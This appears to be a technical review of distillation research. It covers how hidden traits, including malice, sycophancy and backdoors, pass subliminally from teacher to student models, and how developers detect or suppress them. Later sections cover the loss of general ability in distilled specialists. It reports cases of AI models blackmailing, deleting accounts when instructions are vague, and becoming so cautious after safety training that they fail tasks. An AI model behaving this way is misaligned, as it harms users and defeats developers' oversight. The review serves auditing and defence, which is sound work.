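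Egan and colleagues prove that the fraction of the estimate pointing away from the trait is at most the square of the ratio of the trait's inconsistency to the skill's, plus a small error. In the example, the squared ratio is (0.01/0.36)², or less than 0.1%. The proof assumes that the trait is much more consistent than any skill, that its strength doesn't rise and fall with the skills, and that effects specific to one task average out.

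To remove the trait from a student with update Δ, the developer subtracts some multiple α of its movement along the estimated direction:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha \langle \Delta, \hat{u} \rangle \hat{u}$$

Setting α = 1 removes this movement. Much larger values push the student far the opposite way, and the exaggerated behaviour should show what the direction represents.

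### Eight tasks and nine animals

The teachers were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each prompted to love one of nine animals. Five of the eight tasks were to continue a list of colours, people's names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. The other three were reasoning through common-sense questions, reasoning through school mathematics, and summarising news articles. Cloud and colleagues had already used the mathematics task, but to pass on misalignment. With number lists and code, there were ten tasks in total.

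The lion teacher's lists of names contained many Lionels and Leos, and a second filter, which used a language model as a judge, removed more than three quarters of the lists that had passed the first. The control lists didn't go through this second filter, so the extra filtering might explain part of the difference between the lion students and their controls.

All eight tasks passed on some preferences. Lists of names strongly passed on the preference for all nine animals, while results for colours and instruments were less consistent. With news summaries, the whale student named whales almost 100% of the time, but the preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. Students trained on the two reasoning tasks rarely named the animal until the researchers asked them to reason before answering, as they had in training.

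To test removal, Egan and colleagues estimated the direction for each student from the other nine. In their curves, every student had some α between 0 and 1 that brought the preference down to about the base model's level and kept performance on the task. They measured performance by the share of 500 lists that followed the format, accuracy on 1,319 mathematics and 1,221 common-sense questions, and overlap with reference summaries of 200 articles. They had no suitable measure for code.

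Above α = 1, the preference returned and task performance fell sharply. Between about 5 and 8, the students mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer would probably notice that even without knowing what to look for. Above that range, the students produced gibberish.

The preference's return is odd, because these values reverse the movement along the trait direction and might be expected to produce a dislike. A likely explanation is that the researchers edited LoRA's two matrices, A and B, separately. Each update had about 20 million entries, which matches the combined size of A and B and is far smaller than the full weight matrices. The student's behaviour depends on the product BA, which stays the same when both matrices change sign. If this explanation is right, the trait doesn't behave quite like the single straight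 direction in the proof.

Consistency is also weak evidence that the teacher has a trait, because with nine updates in a space of 20 million dimensions, there will practically always be a direction in which all nine move by exactly the same amount. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that STIFLE always returns some direction, and they tell developers to inspect it before removing anything. They don't report trying STIFLE on students of a neutral teacher, which would show what the exaggerated behaviour looks like when the teacher has no trait to find.

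Egan and colleagues also argue that if STIFLE misses a trait because it transfers unevenly, the trait is mostly harmless, since the student won't show it reliably. The blackmail in the Gemini experiments suggests otherwise, because it depended heavily on roleplay prompts but was still harmful. Backdoors, which they leave to future work, are designed to appear only on certain inputs.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt from its data

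STIFLE requires the developer to train about ten students. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe a way to name a trait before training any. Suppose a teacher wrote the data under a hidden system prompt s*. If the base model tries to predict that data under some other prompt s, its expected loss is

$$L(s) = H + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

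The entropy H doesn't depend on s, and the KL term is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt, so the prompt that produced the data predicts it best.

Trying every possible prompt is infeasible, so the method, SALVE, begins with a soft prompt, a set of 128 trainable vectors that replace the system prompt's tokens while the model's weights stay fixed. SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The first attempts are often generic, so it builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the four versions that best predict a sample of the data.

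SALVE produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. LARGO, an earlier method that also puts soft prompts into words, did so in 7 of 20, and seven other methods never did. SALVE also identified the animal from data that hardly changed the student's behaviour, so a positive result means that the data carry a trait, not that the student will pick it up.

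The method was less reliable when the researchers had steered the teacher's activations instead of prompting it. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but discarded it for one that predicted the data better. This could be a serious problem for specialists, because the prompt that best predicts a large set of security reports will probably describe security reports and may omit a faint habit of the teacher's.

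SALVE has at least passed a harder test than identifying a preference for an animal. Hu and colleagues used logit-linear selection to choose ordinary preference data that made students sycophantic or malicious. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs recovered a prompt from which another model could usually guess the trait. One prompt was an instruction to imagine being a malevolent AI. Another run, on data selected for sycophancy, produced only an offer of "the best movie for you".

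### Reading the trait from the student's weights

A buyer may have only the finished student and its public base model. For this case, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* introduces a weight lens, which looks for words that the student's LoRA update promotes. It gives each candidate word w a direction τ<sub>w</sub>, based on how the base model represents phrases ending in that word, and a score:

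$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \tau_w^\top \Delta W_m \rVert^2$$

ΔW<sub>m</sub> is the change to one of the matrices that write to the residual stream. A word scores highly if these changes can push the activations strongly along the word's direction.

The researchers tried the lens on 30 students whose teachers had a preference for one of three animals or three colours. Out of 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the right one first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, it ranked a related word first, "kitten" for the cat students and "turquoise" for a teal student. The lens ranks some word first even for a student with no trait, so the researchers also compared scores with those of ten neutral students. A randomly chosen student with a trait outscored a randomly chosen neutral one at least 99.8% of the time.

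The same students show why inspecting weights can work better than testing behaviour. They were versions of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that also interprets prompts for an image generator. After training only on number lists, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated pictures as slightly more similar to whatever their teacher preferred. The generator drew owls 7.9 percentage points more often for "A creature of the night" when the prompt was interpreted by a student whose teacher preferred owls. Students whose teachers preferred a colour hardly changed the colours in the pictures, but the lens ranked the teacher's colour first for 14 of these 15 students.

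Negative attitudes were harder to identify. For 19 students whose teachers hated owls, cats or crimson, the hated thing was never among the lens's top ten words, which included words such as "coward" and "stressful" instead. A modified version of the lens, which repeatedly removed the top word's direction and searched again, found the hated thing for 10 of the 19. A habit of terminating accounts when the instructions are vague would be even harder to identify, because no single word describes it.

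### Limiting the trait during training

If the developer already knows the trait, they can try to stop the student from learning it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, begin with a system prompt that produces the trait and several neutral prompts. For each training example, they calculate how much more probable the trait prompt makes the teacher's reply:

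$$G = \log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{trait prompt}) - \text{average} \log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{neutral prompts})$$

G predicts the effect of a group of examples much better than the effect of a single one. For single examples, its correlation with the movement caused by one training step was between 0.05 and 0.27. When the researchers sorted the examples into ten groups by G and trained a student on each group, the group's average G correlated with the movement after 200 steps at 0.77 to 0.85. This difference helps explain why filters that judge examples one at a time perform so badly.

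During training, they estimate the student's movement δ along the trait direction from its probabilities for a fixed set of answers. They add a penalty when δ leaves a narrow corridor around zero:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\left[\max(0, \delta - \tau_{\text{high}})^2 + \max(0, \tau_{\text{low}} - \delta)^2\right]$$

Inside the corridor, training proceeds as usual. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B students trained on number lists:

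| Trait | Original model | Ordinary SFT | With the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |

The corridor lowered the Qwen students' accuracy on the number task by at most 0.14 percentage points, but it lowered Llama students' accuracy by about 4 points when the trait was an animal preference. A more general KL penalty, which discourages any change from the base model's predictions, reduced malicious answers to the same level but lowered accuracy by about 12 points.

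A developer can use the general penalty without knowing what the trait is, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* suggests that the penalty's downside depends largely on timing. In what the paper calls liminal training, the penalty is at full strength for the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to zero. It applies to the student's predictions, whereas the penalty that increased transfer in Feng and colleagues' experiments applied to the size of the weights.

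Across five models trained on number lists, the average probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 3.0 percentage points with ordinary training and 0.2 with liminal training. For students trained on mathematical reasoning, it rose by 3.3 and 0.9 points. Their scores on school mathematics improved by 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training. Liminal training worked less well for some models. Gemma's preference for the animal still rose by 4.1 points, and Llama lost 7.3 points in mathematics. Paraphrasing the prompts and freezing some layers worked less consistently.

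In a more practical test, a teacher solved mathematics problems in French, and the researchers wanted a student that learned the mathematics but still answered English questions in English. Averaged over training, an ordinary student replied in French 74.6% of the time. With liminal training, the rate was 5.5%, the same as before training, and the student's mathematics score rose from 29.3% to 51.8%, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary student. Keeping the penalty constant also suppressed the French but raised the score only to 38.2%.

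This trait was plainly visible in the data, so the experiment doesn't show that liminal training blocks a hidden trait of similar complexity. The researchers also tried to pass on misalignment subliminally, but it didn't transfer reliably enough for them to test their method on it.

The five methods require different things of the developer, though none requires the teacher's weights:

| Method | What the developer must have | Must they know the trait? | Hardest trait tested |
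|---|---|---|---|
| STIFLE | Teacher's text on many tasks, base model, several trained students | Not to find it, but they need a test for it to choose α | Animal preferences |
| SALVE | Training data, base model | No | Sycophancy and malice |
| Weight lens | Student's LoRA update, base model, and neutral students for comparison | No, but a candidate word must fit it | Hatred of an animal or colour |
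| Corridor | Training data, base model, control of training | Yes | Malicious answers |
| Liminal training | Training data, base model, control of training | No | Answering in French |

### Could a developer certify a student?

A dispositional bound has to cover traits that nobody has named. For a named trait, a developer can estimate an upper limit on how often it appears. For example, if a student deletes nothing in 300 independent ambiguous tasks, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its true deletion rate on tasks of that kind is below about 1%. This result doesn't extend to other traits, or to tasks unlike those tested.

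To certify more than this, the developer would need a test with a known miss rate for traits it wasn't designed to detect. None of the five methods comes with such a rate. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) sets a similar standard for tests run before training, and its experiments show why the rate is hard to establish. In one experiment, a teacher favoured a particular company, and Madl removed the company's name from the training loss. The student's probability of giving the name still rose to 0.40 on average, because related words carried the preference. Scanning the finished student for unusually probable words can catch this.

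The same kind of scan failed on sycophancy, here meaning a tendency to agree with false statements. Madl masked the words that expressed agreement or correction, but the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. Four audits missed the trait in two model families.

Methods that treat a trait as one direction may also capture only part of it. Dubiński and colleagues searched for a steering vector that would reproduce what their student had learned about predicting a small random network. The best vector did as well as the student on ordinary inputs, but on inputs unlike those in training, it explained 11% of the variation in the network's outputs, while the student explained 29%. A direction in the space of all weights can capture more than a steering vector at one layer, so this result doesn't show that STIFLE would fail. But the corridor limits movement along one measured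 direction, and Liu and colleagues say that longer training might let the trait develop outside it.

What a student inherits also depends on the distillation method. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that backdoors that made a teacher refuse requests hardly passed to students trained on its sampled text, but could pass much more strongly to students trained on its probabilities. A clean audit of a student trained on text is therefore weak evidence that one trained on the same teacher's probabilities is also clean.

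A developer can catch a trait without thinking of it first, which is the strongest reply to these doubts. STIFLE, SALVE and the weight lens used different evidence, and all three revealed traits that nobody had specified in advance. Distillation can even make a hidden trait easier to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied 14 models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk, and a student distilled from each. Under three different system prompts, the share of answers that admitted to the quirk averaged about 4%, 7% and 22% for the original models and peaked at 16%, 40% and 65% for the students.

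These differences matter because an auditor can ask more than once. If answers are independent, a model that admits to its quirk 16% of the time has an 83% chance of admitting to it at least once in ten answers, compared with 34% for a model that admits to it 4% of the time. An auditing model with no list of possible quirks identified them faster from the students' answers than from the teachers', and students of a harmless teacher didn't start making false confessions. A developer who distrusts a teacher could therefore distil it just to question the student.

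These results are good evidence that developers can find traits they didn't already suspect. They don't guarantee that a student has no hidden traits, because the success rates come from traits that researchers planted and knew how to recognise. The methods may also all miss a habit that appears only in rare situations, since it may leave little trace in the training data, never come up in an interview, and have no word for the weight lens to find. A developer who tries all of these methods and finds nothing has fairly good evidence that the student has no strong, simple preference that affects everything it does. The evidence is much weaker for ruling out a habit like deleting accounts, which appears only when the instructions leave the student a choice.

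## Small students of mathematical reasoning and their loss of general ability

The experiments so far mostly concern what a student tends to do, rather than what it can do. A common argument is that small specialists are limited almost automatically, because a small model has to give up general ability to become good at one thing. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, after they taught small students to solve mathematical word problems and the students' scores on other kinds of reasoning collapsed.

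### Better at word problems, worse at other reasoning

The teacher was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model that the researchers presumed to have at least 175 billion parameters. The students were four sizes of FlanT5, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. For each of the 7,000 training questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the teacher wrote 40 step-by-step solutions. The researchers kept the roughly 130,000 solutions that reached the right answer. OpenAI's interface gave the teacher's probabilities for its five most likely tokens at each position, and the students learned to match those probabilities.

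To measure general ability, the researchers used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 26 difficult tasks such as working out dates and judging what caused an event. They either asked for the answer alone or used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after distillation:

| Student | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard, answer only | BIG-Bench Hard, chain of thought |
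|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million parameters | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| 760 million | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| 11 billion | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

Fu and colleagues explained this in terms of capacity. A large model has more capacity but spreads it over a wide range of tasks. A small model can compete with larger ones only by concentrating its capacity on one task. Their largest student averaged 40.8% on GSM8K and three other sets of word problems, ahead of the 35.9% scored by LaMDA, a general Google model with 137 billion parameters. In their view, a small model loses general abilities when it specialises, while a large model can keep many of them.

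If this were true in general, training a small model to specialize would automatically limit its other capabilities. For example, a student that used all its capacity to learn software security would have none left for chemistry.

### Were the students really full?

The timing of the losses counts against the capacity argument. By the first checkpoints, after 10,000 to 20,000 training examples, the chain-of-thought score had already fallen to zero and the answer-only score had dropped from about 30% to about 10%. The students' mathematics kept improving gradually long after that. If learning mathematics displaced other abilities because the students lacked capacity, the losses should have grown along with the gains.

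The scores are also too low to be explained by a loss of reasoning alone. Most tasks in BIG-Bench Hard offer a fixed set of answers, so random guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. A student that could no longer reason could still guess, so one that scores zero must have stopped giving answers that the grader accepts. The smallest student scored 24.2% before distillation, about the same as guessing, so it probably had little general reasoning to lose.

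In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on questions without worked examples. Its score on such questions rose, but it gradually lost the ability to answer when the prompt included worked examples. The problems came from GSM8K in both cases, so the student had the mathematical skill but couldn't use it in one of the two formats. This doesn't directly explain the zeros in the table, because those students trained on a mixture of formats, but every example they saw was still a mathematics problem.

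The number of parameters must limit what a model can do at some point, but later models suggest that the FlanT5 students were far from that limit. In *Democratizing Reasoning Ability*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write new solutions over several rounds, aimed at a student's mistakes. Their 6-billion-parameter student reached 33.1% on GSM8K, compared with 27.1% for the 11-billion-parameter FlanT5 student, though they didn't measure what it lost on other tasks. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about a seventh the size of the largest FlanT5, gets 72.8% on GSM8K and 74.2% on a test of common sense before any such distillation.

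### What newer students lose

Recent experiments mostly report much smaller losses of general ability than those of 2023, but warnings about forgetting are still common in papers on distilling reasoning. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, a 2026 paper on small students, attributes forgetting to fine-tuning on solutions to one type of task, which shifts the student towards that task at the expense of broader abilities.

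In *MIND*, Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of distilling mathematical reasoning and observed that the older methods often made a 1.5-billion-parameter student worse at tasks only slightly different from its training. With one method, its score on a set of competition-style problems rose from 50.4% to 52.6%, while its GSM8K score fell from 72.8% to 70.3%. On tests of common sense and science, the four older methods lowered this student's score by at most 4.0 points on any one test. The same methods lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's scores on these tests by up to 5.6 points and an 8-billion-parameter student's by up to 3.2, so the results aren't evidence of a special weakness in very small models.

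The 4-point loss was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The small model had scored 24.75% before training, about what guessing would get, so its eight fewer correct answers afterward don't show that it lost knowledge of science. With Cui and colleagues' own method, which gives more weight to the solutions the student can currently learn from best, all three students improved on all six tests.

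Larger students can gain a great deal in mathematics and keep most of what they had. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long solutions to mathematics and coding problems by DeepSeek-R1. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. They also trained students on solutions by another teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, and tried both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table gives the scores on four other tests:

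| Model | MMLU (many subjects) | ARC-Challenge (science) | Following instructions | School mathematics in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.1 | 49.4 | 78.7 | 42.3 |
| QwQ teacher | 71.2 | 49.7 | 42.5 | 19.1 |
| 17,000 R1 solutions, full fine-tuning | 73.0 | 49.0 | 77.8 | 33.7 |
| 17,000 R1 solutions, LoRA | 75.5 | 47.3 | 78.4 | 38.7 |
| 17,000 QwQ solutions, full fine-tuning | 78.4 | 49.5 | 75.8 | 33.0 |
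| 17,000 QwQ solutions, LoRA | 78.5 | 46.7 | 74.1 | 30.6 |
| 7,000 QwQ solutions, full fine-tuning | 79.8 | 48.6 | 70.6 | 30.1 |

The student trained on 7,000 QwQ solutions lost more on the last two tests than the one trained on 17,000, so forgetting did not always increase with more training data. LoRA protected the multilingual score when R1 was the teacher but not when QwQ was.

The students' biggest losses are in school mathematics, even though they had just become much better at competition mathematics. They can probably still do the arithmetic, but handle other languages worse or present their answers in a way the grader doesn't expect. The QwQ teacher did very badly on the school mathematics test and on following instructions, so part of its students' apparent loss of ability may be behavior they inherited from it.

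Li and colleagues also found that a student trained only on solutions with wrong final answers still made most of the improvement. It averaged 63.1% on four mathematics tests, compared with 66.3% for a student trained on correct solutions and 56.7% for the original model. Shuffling the reasoning steps removed the whole improvement. The student seems to have learned ways of organising its work, such as checking and backtracking, more than new mathematics. There is little reason to expect such habits to displace its knowledge of history or chemistry.

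In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled a skill from outside mathematics. Their students had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing triples and getting feedback on whether each one fit. Models tend to propose triples that fit their current guess, so the researchers trained Qwen3 students with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 72,000 turns by teachers, including some prompted to try opposites. The students' GSM8K scores fell by at most 2%.

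An 8-billion-parameter student even got better at correcting its mathematics. When told an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 33% for the original model. However, GSM8K is only one test, and it also measures step-by-step reasoning, so it is weak evidence of what happened to factual knowledge. This student had also learned from its own answers to a better prompt, which were presumably close to what it would have written anyway.

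In *MetaGDPO*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest recent evidence that small students are especially prone to losing general ability. They fine-tuned models on LIMO, a set of 817 very hard mathematics problems with worked solutions. Training on LIMO can improve models with 32 billion parameters, but Qwen3-8B's average score on three general tests fell from 72.1% to 63.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from GPQA, where its score fell from 59.1% to 34.3%. The other two scores moved by about one point each.

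This student's average in mathematics also fell, from 79.2% to 70.6%, so it lost general ability without improving at mathematics. Small students often learn poorly from long, difficult solutions. According to work cited in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), they learn better from short ones, and even a small amount of data with long solutions can make them much worse.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model on 5,000 questions from several subjects, including some it could already answer, using an objective that penalized moving far from its starting point. Its averages rose to 80.1% in mathematics and 76.8% on the general tests, so its size of 8 billion parameters did not force a trade-off between the two.

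### The same gain with and without the loss

A better test of the capacity argument keeps the student's size fixed and changes how it learns. *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this with five Qwen models that had no chat training, using the same 50,000 mathematics problems for all of them.

Some students learned from fixed solutions by ordinary SFT. Others used reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for correct final answers. The rest used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own attempts. The teacher was either a larger model or a copy of the student that had already been through SFT or reinforcement learning. The first number in each cell is the change in mathematics, in percentage points, and the second is the average change on seven general tests, including BIG-Bench Hard:

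| Training | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on fixed solutions | −2.4, −1.0 | +9.8, −4.5 | +14.9, −2.9 | +16.0, −2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | +5.2, +1.0 | +6.5, +0.2 | +10.0, +0.7 | +14.1, +0.8 |
| Own attempts, graded by SFT copy | −3.7, −0.2 | +2.2, −2.7 | +8.9, −2.2 | +13.0, −4.1 |
| Own attempts, graded by reinforcement-learning copy | +6.1, +1.4 | +6.2, −0.2 | +10.8, 0.0 | +14.2, +0.8 |
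| Own attempts, graded by untrained Qwen3-14B | +2.8, −0.9 | −0.8, −1.3 | +1.3, +0.2 | +0.2, −1.1 |

The two 8-billion-parameter students that learned from copies of themselves started from the same weights and gained 13.0 and 14.2 points in mathematics. Outside mathematics, one lost 4.1 points and the other gained 0.8, so the improvement in mathematics can't have required the loss.

The smallest model forgot least under SFT, although the capacity argument implies it should have forgotten most. But it also learned nothing from the solutions, so this is weak evidence about how size affects forgetting.

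To find out where the loss comes from, Xu and colleagues measured how far training moved each model's next-token predictions on the mathematics tests and on the general ones. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence, and took the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{D_{\text{general}}}{D_{\text{maths}}}$$

For the 8-billion-parameter model, SFT changed the predictions by 0.0692 on mathematics and 0.0295 on the general tests, so ρ, the ratio of the general change to the mathematics change, is 0.43. For the student of the reinforcement-learning copy, the changes were 0.0379 and 0.0028, and ρ is 0.07. Forgetting was more consistently associated with the change on the general tests than with the change on mathematics. A student can evidently learn a lot about its subject while its other predictions barely change.

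The researchers suggest that students trained on fixed solutions learn general habits of responding along with the mathematics. The SFT copies learned to begin their answers with words like "Okay" and "Alright", which the untrained students hardly ever did. Ignoring the teacher's grade for the first token raised the students' mathematics scores by an average of 3.4 points but barely changed their general scores, so this habit didn't cause the forgetting.

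Other comparisons favour reinforcement learning over SFT. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that SFT on mathematics often harmed performance on tasks that don't involve reasoning, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on 47,000 mathematics examples largely kept its abilities. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports some loss with both methods, but more with SFT.

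A popular explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, while SFT trains it on text from another source. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested this in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* by having a teacher model score either its own solutions or the student's attempts, with everything else unchanged. The students were 1-billion-parameter Llama models, which learned medical, scientific or arithmetical reasoning from the full probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

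Forgetting depended heavily on the learning rate and little on who wrote the text. At the lower of two rates, the average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. With the KL divergence in its usual direction, as defined earlier, the students scored 71% to 73% on their target tasks at either rate. So even a student with 1 billion parameters could learn its speciality about as well with almost no forgetting as with a lot. These results also fit the third row of the table above, where students forgot a good deal while training on their own attempts.

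A student's size limits how much it learns. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes on-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B into students with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. When the models answered without a separate reasoning phase, the students reached 92%, 74% and 55% of the teacher's score, respectively, on three mathematics tests. This shortfall is in mathematics, the students' own subject, and doesn't imply that they lost ability in other areas.

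### Three reasons for a low score

Suppose a student model trained on mathematics scores 30% on a chemistry exam. It may never have been better at chemistry, the mathematics training may have overwritten what it had learned, or it may still be able to solve the problems but answer in the wrong format. Each explanation needs a different test.

A developer can check whether the student ever had the ability by giving the same exam to the base model. A later drop in score means little unless the base model did clearly better than guessing. One attempt per question may not be enough to show the ability. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the smallest base model solved 4.8% of the mathematics problems on a single attempt, averaged over the three tests, but solved 51.2% at least once in 32 or 48 attempts. After distillation without a separate reasoning phase, it solved 32.8% on a single attempt.

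In all 27 comparisons in that work, the student's single-attempt score after distillation was lower than the share of problems it could solve in many attempts before distillation. Much of the training therefore seems to have made existing abilities more reliable. Researchers disagree about how general this is, and *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) cites studies on both sides. There was one clear exception among the 4-billion-parameter students, where the share of 2026 AIME problems solved at least once rose from 40% to 70%.

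Repeated attempts work only for questions whose answers are hard to guess. A model that picks at random from four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries.

Detecting the wrong format means separating how often the student gives an answer that can be marked from how often those answers are right:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{markable answer}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{markable answer})$$

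A score of 30% could come from a student that answers every question and gets 30% right, or from one that gives a markable answer to 40% of the questions and gets 75% of those right. The second student is much better at chemistry, unless it answers only the easy questions.

*Solving Without Stopping* uses this distinction and controls for easy questions by comparing accuracy only on problems that the model answered both before and after training. When the smallest student learned to reason at length, its accuracy on those problems rose by 11.5 points. But the share of attempts with a marked answer fell by 25.1 points, because the student often kept reasoning until it ran out of space, so its overall score rose by only 5.6 points. In many unfinished attempts, the correct value appeared early in the text, but the student kept writing without marking it as the answer. The student had trained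 on mathematics, so unfinished attempts could easily distort scores at least as much in a subject it had not trained on.

Knowledge that training has overwritten should return slowly in a relearning test. The questions used for the brief retraining must not contain the answers to the final test, or the student could learn them afresh. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled case in which researchers trained a model on one task and then on another. Performance on the first task collapsed within about 150 steps of training on the second. Brief retraining on the first task at that point restored the score to nearly 100%, and retraining at the end of the second task still restored it to 96%. A model without the knowledge would have scored close to zero. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that a different prompt can sometimes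 restore a lost ability without any retraining.

The experiments on mathematics students mostly report exam scores, which can rule out only some explanations for the loss of general ability. The three larger FlanT5 models scored above chance before distillation, so they had some general reasoning to lose. Scores of zero afterward show that the answers were in the wrong form, but the students may also have lost some reasoning.

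One of the models tested by Zhang and colleagues gives a clearer example. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on LIMO together with 1,000 examples of safe behaviour:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.7% | 46.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 48.7% | 53.5% |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 65.5% | 18.7% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 35.9% | 42.4% |

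A model that had forgotten school mathematics wouldn't improve at olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues note that the safety examples often made models so cautious that they failed to complete tasks. A similar problem, or another fault in how the model answers, explains these losses much better than missing knowledge does.

Rising scores also need careful interpretation. Training on mathematics and code raised one of Li and colleagues' students from 74.1% to 79.8% on MMLU, which covers subjects such as law and history. The student presumably learned no law from those problems, so it probably got better at working through exam questions. Small losses, such as most of those in Xu and colleagues' table, could have any of the three causes or a mixture of them.

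### When the loss is large

General scores fell furthest when the student was an old, weak model trained on a single type of problem, when the learning rate was high, or when training on a few hundred very hard examples also hurt the student's mathematics. With a recent base model and a moderate learning rate, students usually lost less than five points on average, and some lost nothing. The file-deleting student described earlier was typical, losing under three points on MMLU. Size matters mainly because unsuitable training data damages small students more easily.

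Losses of this kind are far too small to limit anyone. The worst average loss in Xu and colleagues' table left the student with 91% of its original general score. A developer could cause a larger drop by raising the learning rate, but most developers try to avoid forgetting, so specialists will tend to keep more of their general ability as distillation methods improve.

Even a very large drop in score would not show the limit of what a student can do, because other prompts or a little retraining might reverse it. The FlanT5 students that scored zero might have recovered their reasoning after a few hundred examples or had to relearn it from the beginning, and a score of zero is consistent with both.

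## Domain students in chemistry, physics and software security

The mathematics students mostly learned from general-purpose teachers. In other subjects, developers sometimes adapt a general model to the subject first and then have it write the student's training text. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this two-stage process in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* and found that the student ends up with much the same balance between domain skill and general ability as its teacher, so developers can shift the student's balance by changing how they train the teacher.

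### Teachers that learned only from answers

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, a chat model that normally reasons at length before it answers. Each copy was trained on chemistry, physics or translation. The chemistry data covered 14 kinds of task, such as predicting the product of a reaction, and the physics data consisted of university-level problems. The translation tasks were between English and eight other languages, including Swahili and Telugu.

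The training data gave only the final answers. Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and training on answers doesn't determine which of them the model will write. The probability of an answer a to a question q is the sum over all the chains of reasoning τ that end in it:

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_{\tau \to a} \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 90% of attempts. It might derive the answer carefully in 80% of attempts and guess it in 10%, or the reverse. The loss on the answer is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, in both cases, but a student that imitates the model's reasoning would learn very different habits in each.

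The researchers adapted the teachers by full fine-tuning, by LoRA at rank 64, or by layer-selective tuning, which changes only the bottom four and top sixteen layers. Each teacher then wrote reasoning and answers for questions in its domain. The researchers kept complete responses with correct answers in chemistry and physics, and the best-scoring 20% in translation. The students were fresh copies of Qwen3-8B, all fully fine-tuned with the same settings. Students within a domain trained on equal amounts of text, so differences between them should come from what their teachers wrote.

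The table gives scores on the trained tasks, on other questions in the same domain, and on five general tests of mathematics, programming and complex reasoning. Each cell shows the teacher's score and then its student's:

| How the teacher learned | Chemistry, trained tasks | Chemistry, other questions | Chemistry, general tests | Physics, trained tasks | Physics, other questions | Physics, general tests |
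|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 | 90.2 | 68.6 | 42.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.7 → 40.6 | 57.7 → 46.1 | 33.6 → 25.2 | 90.7 → 91.9 | 68.4 → 68.5 | 16.3 → 14.1 |
| LoRA | 28.6 → 29.8 | 60.4 → 59.3 | 42.7 → 34.9 | 92.8 → 91.9 | 69.0 → 69.9 | 38.0 → 38.3 |
| Layer-selective | 29.6 → 29.5 | 60.2 → 60.5 | 44.0 → 42.1 | 93.7 → 92.8 | 70.1 → 70.8 | 38.5 → 40.8 |

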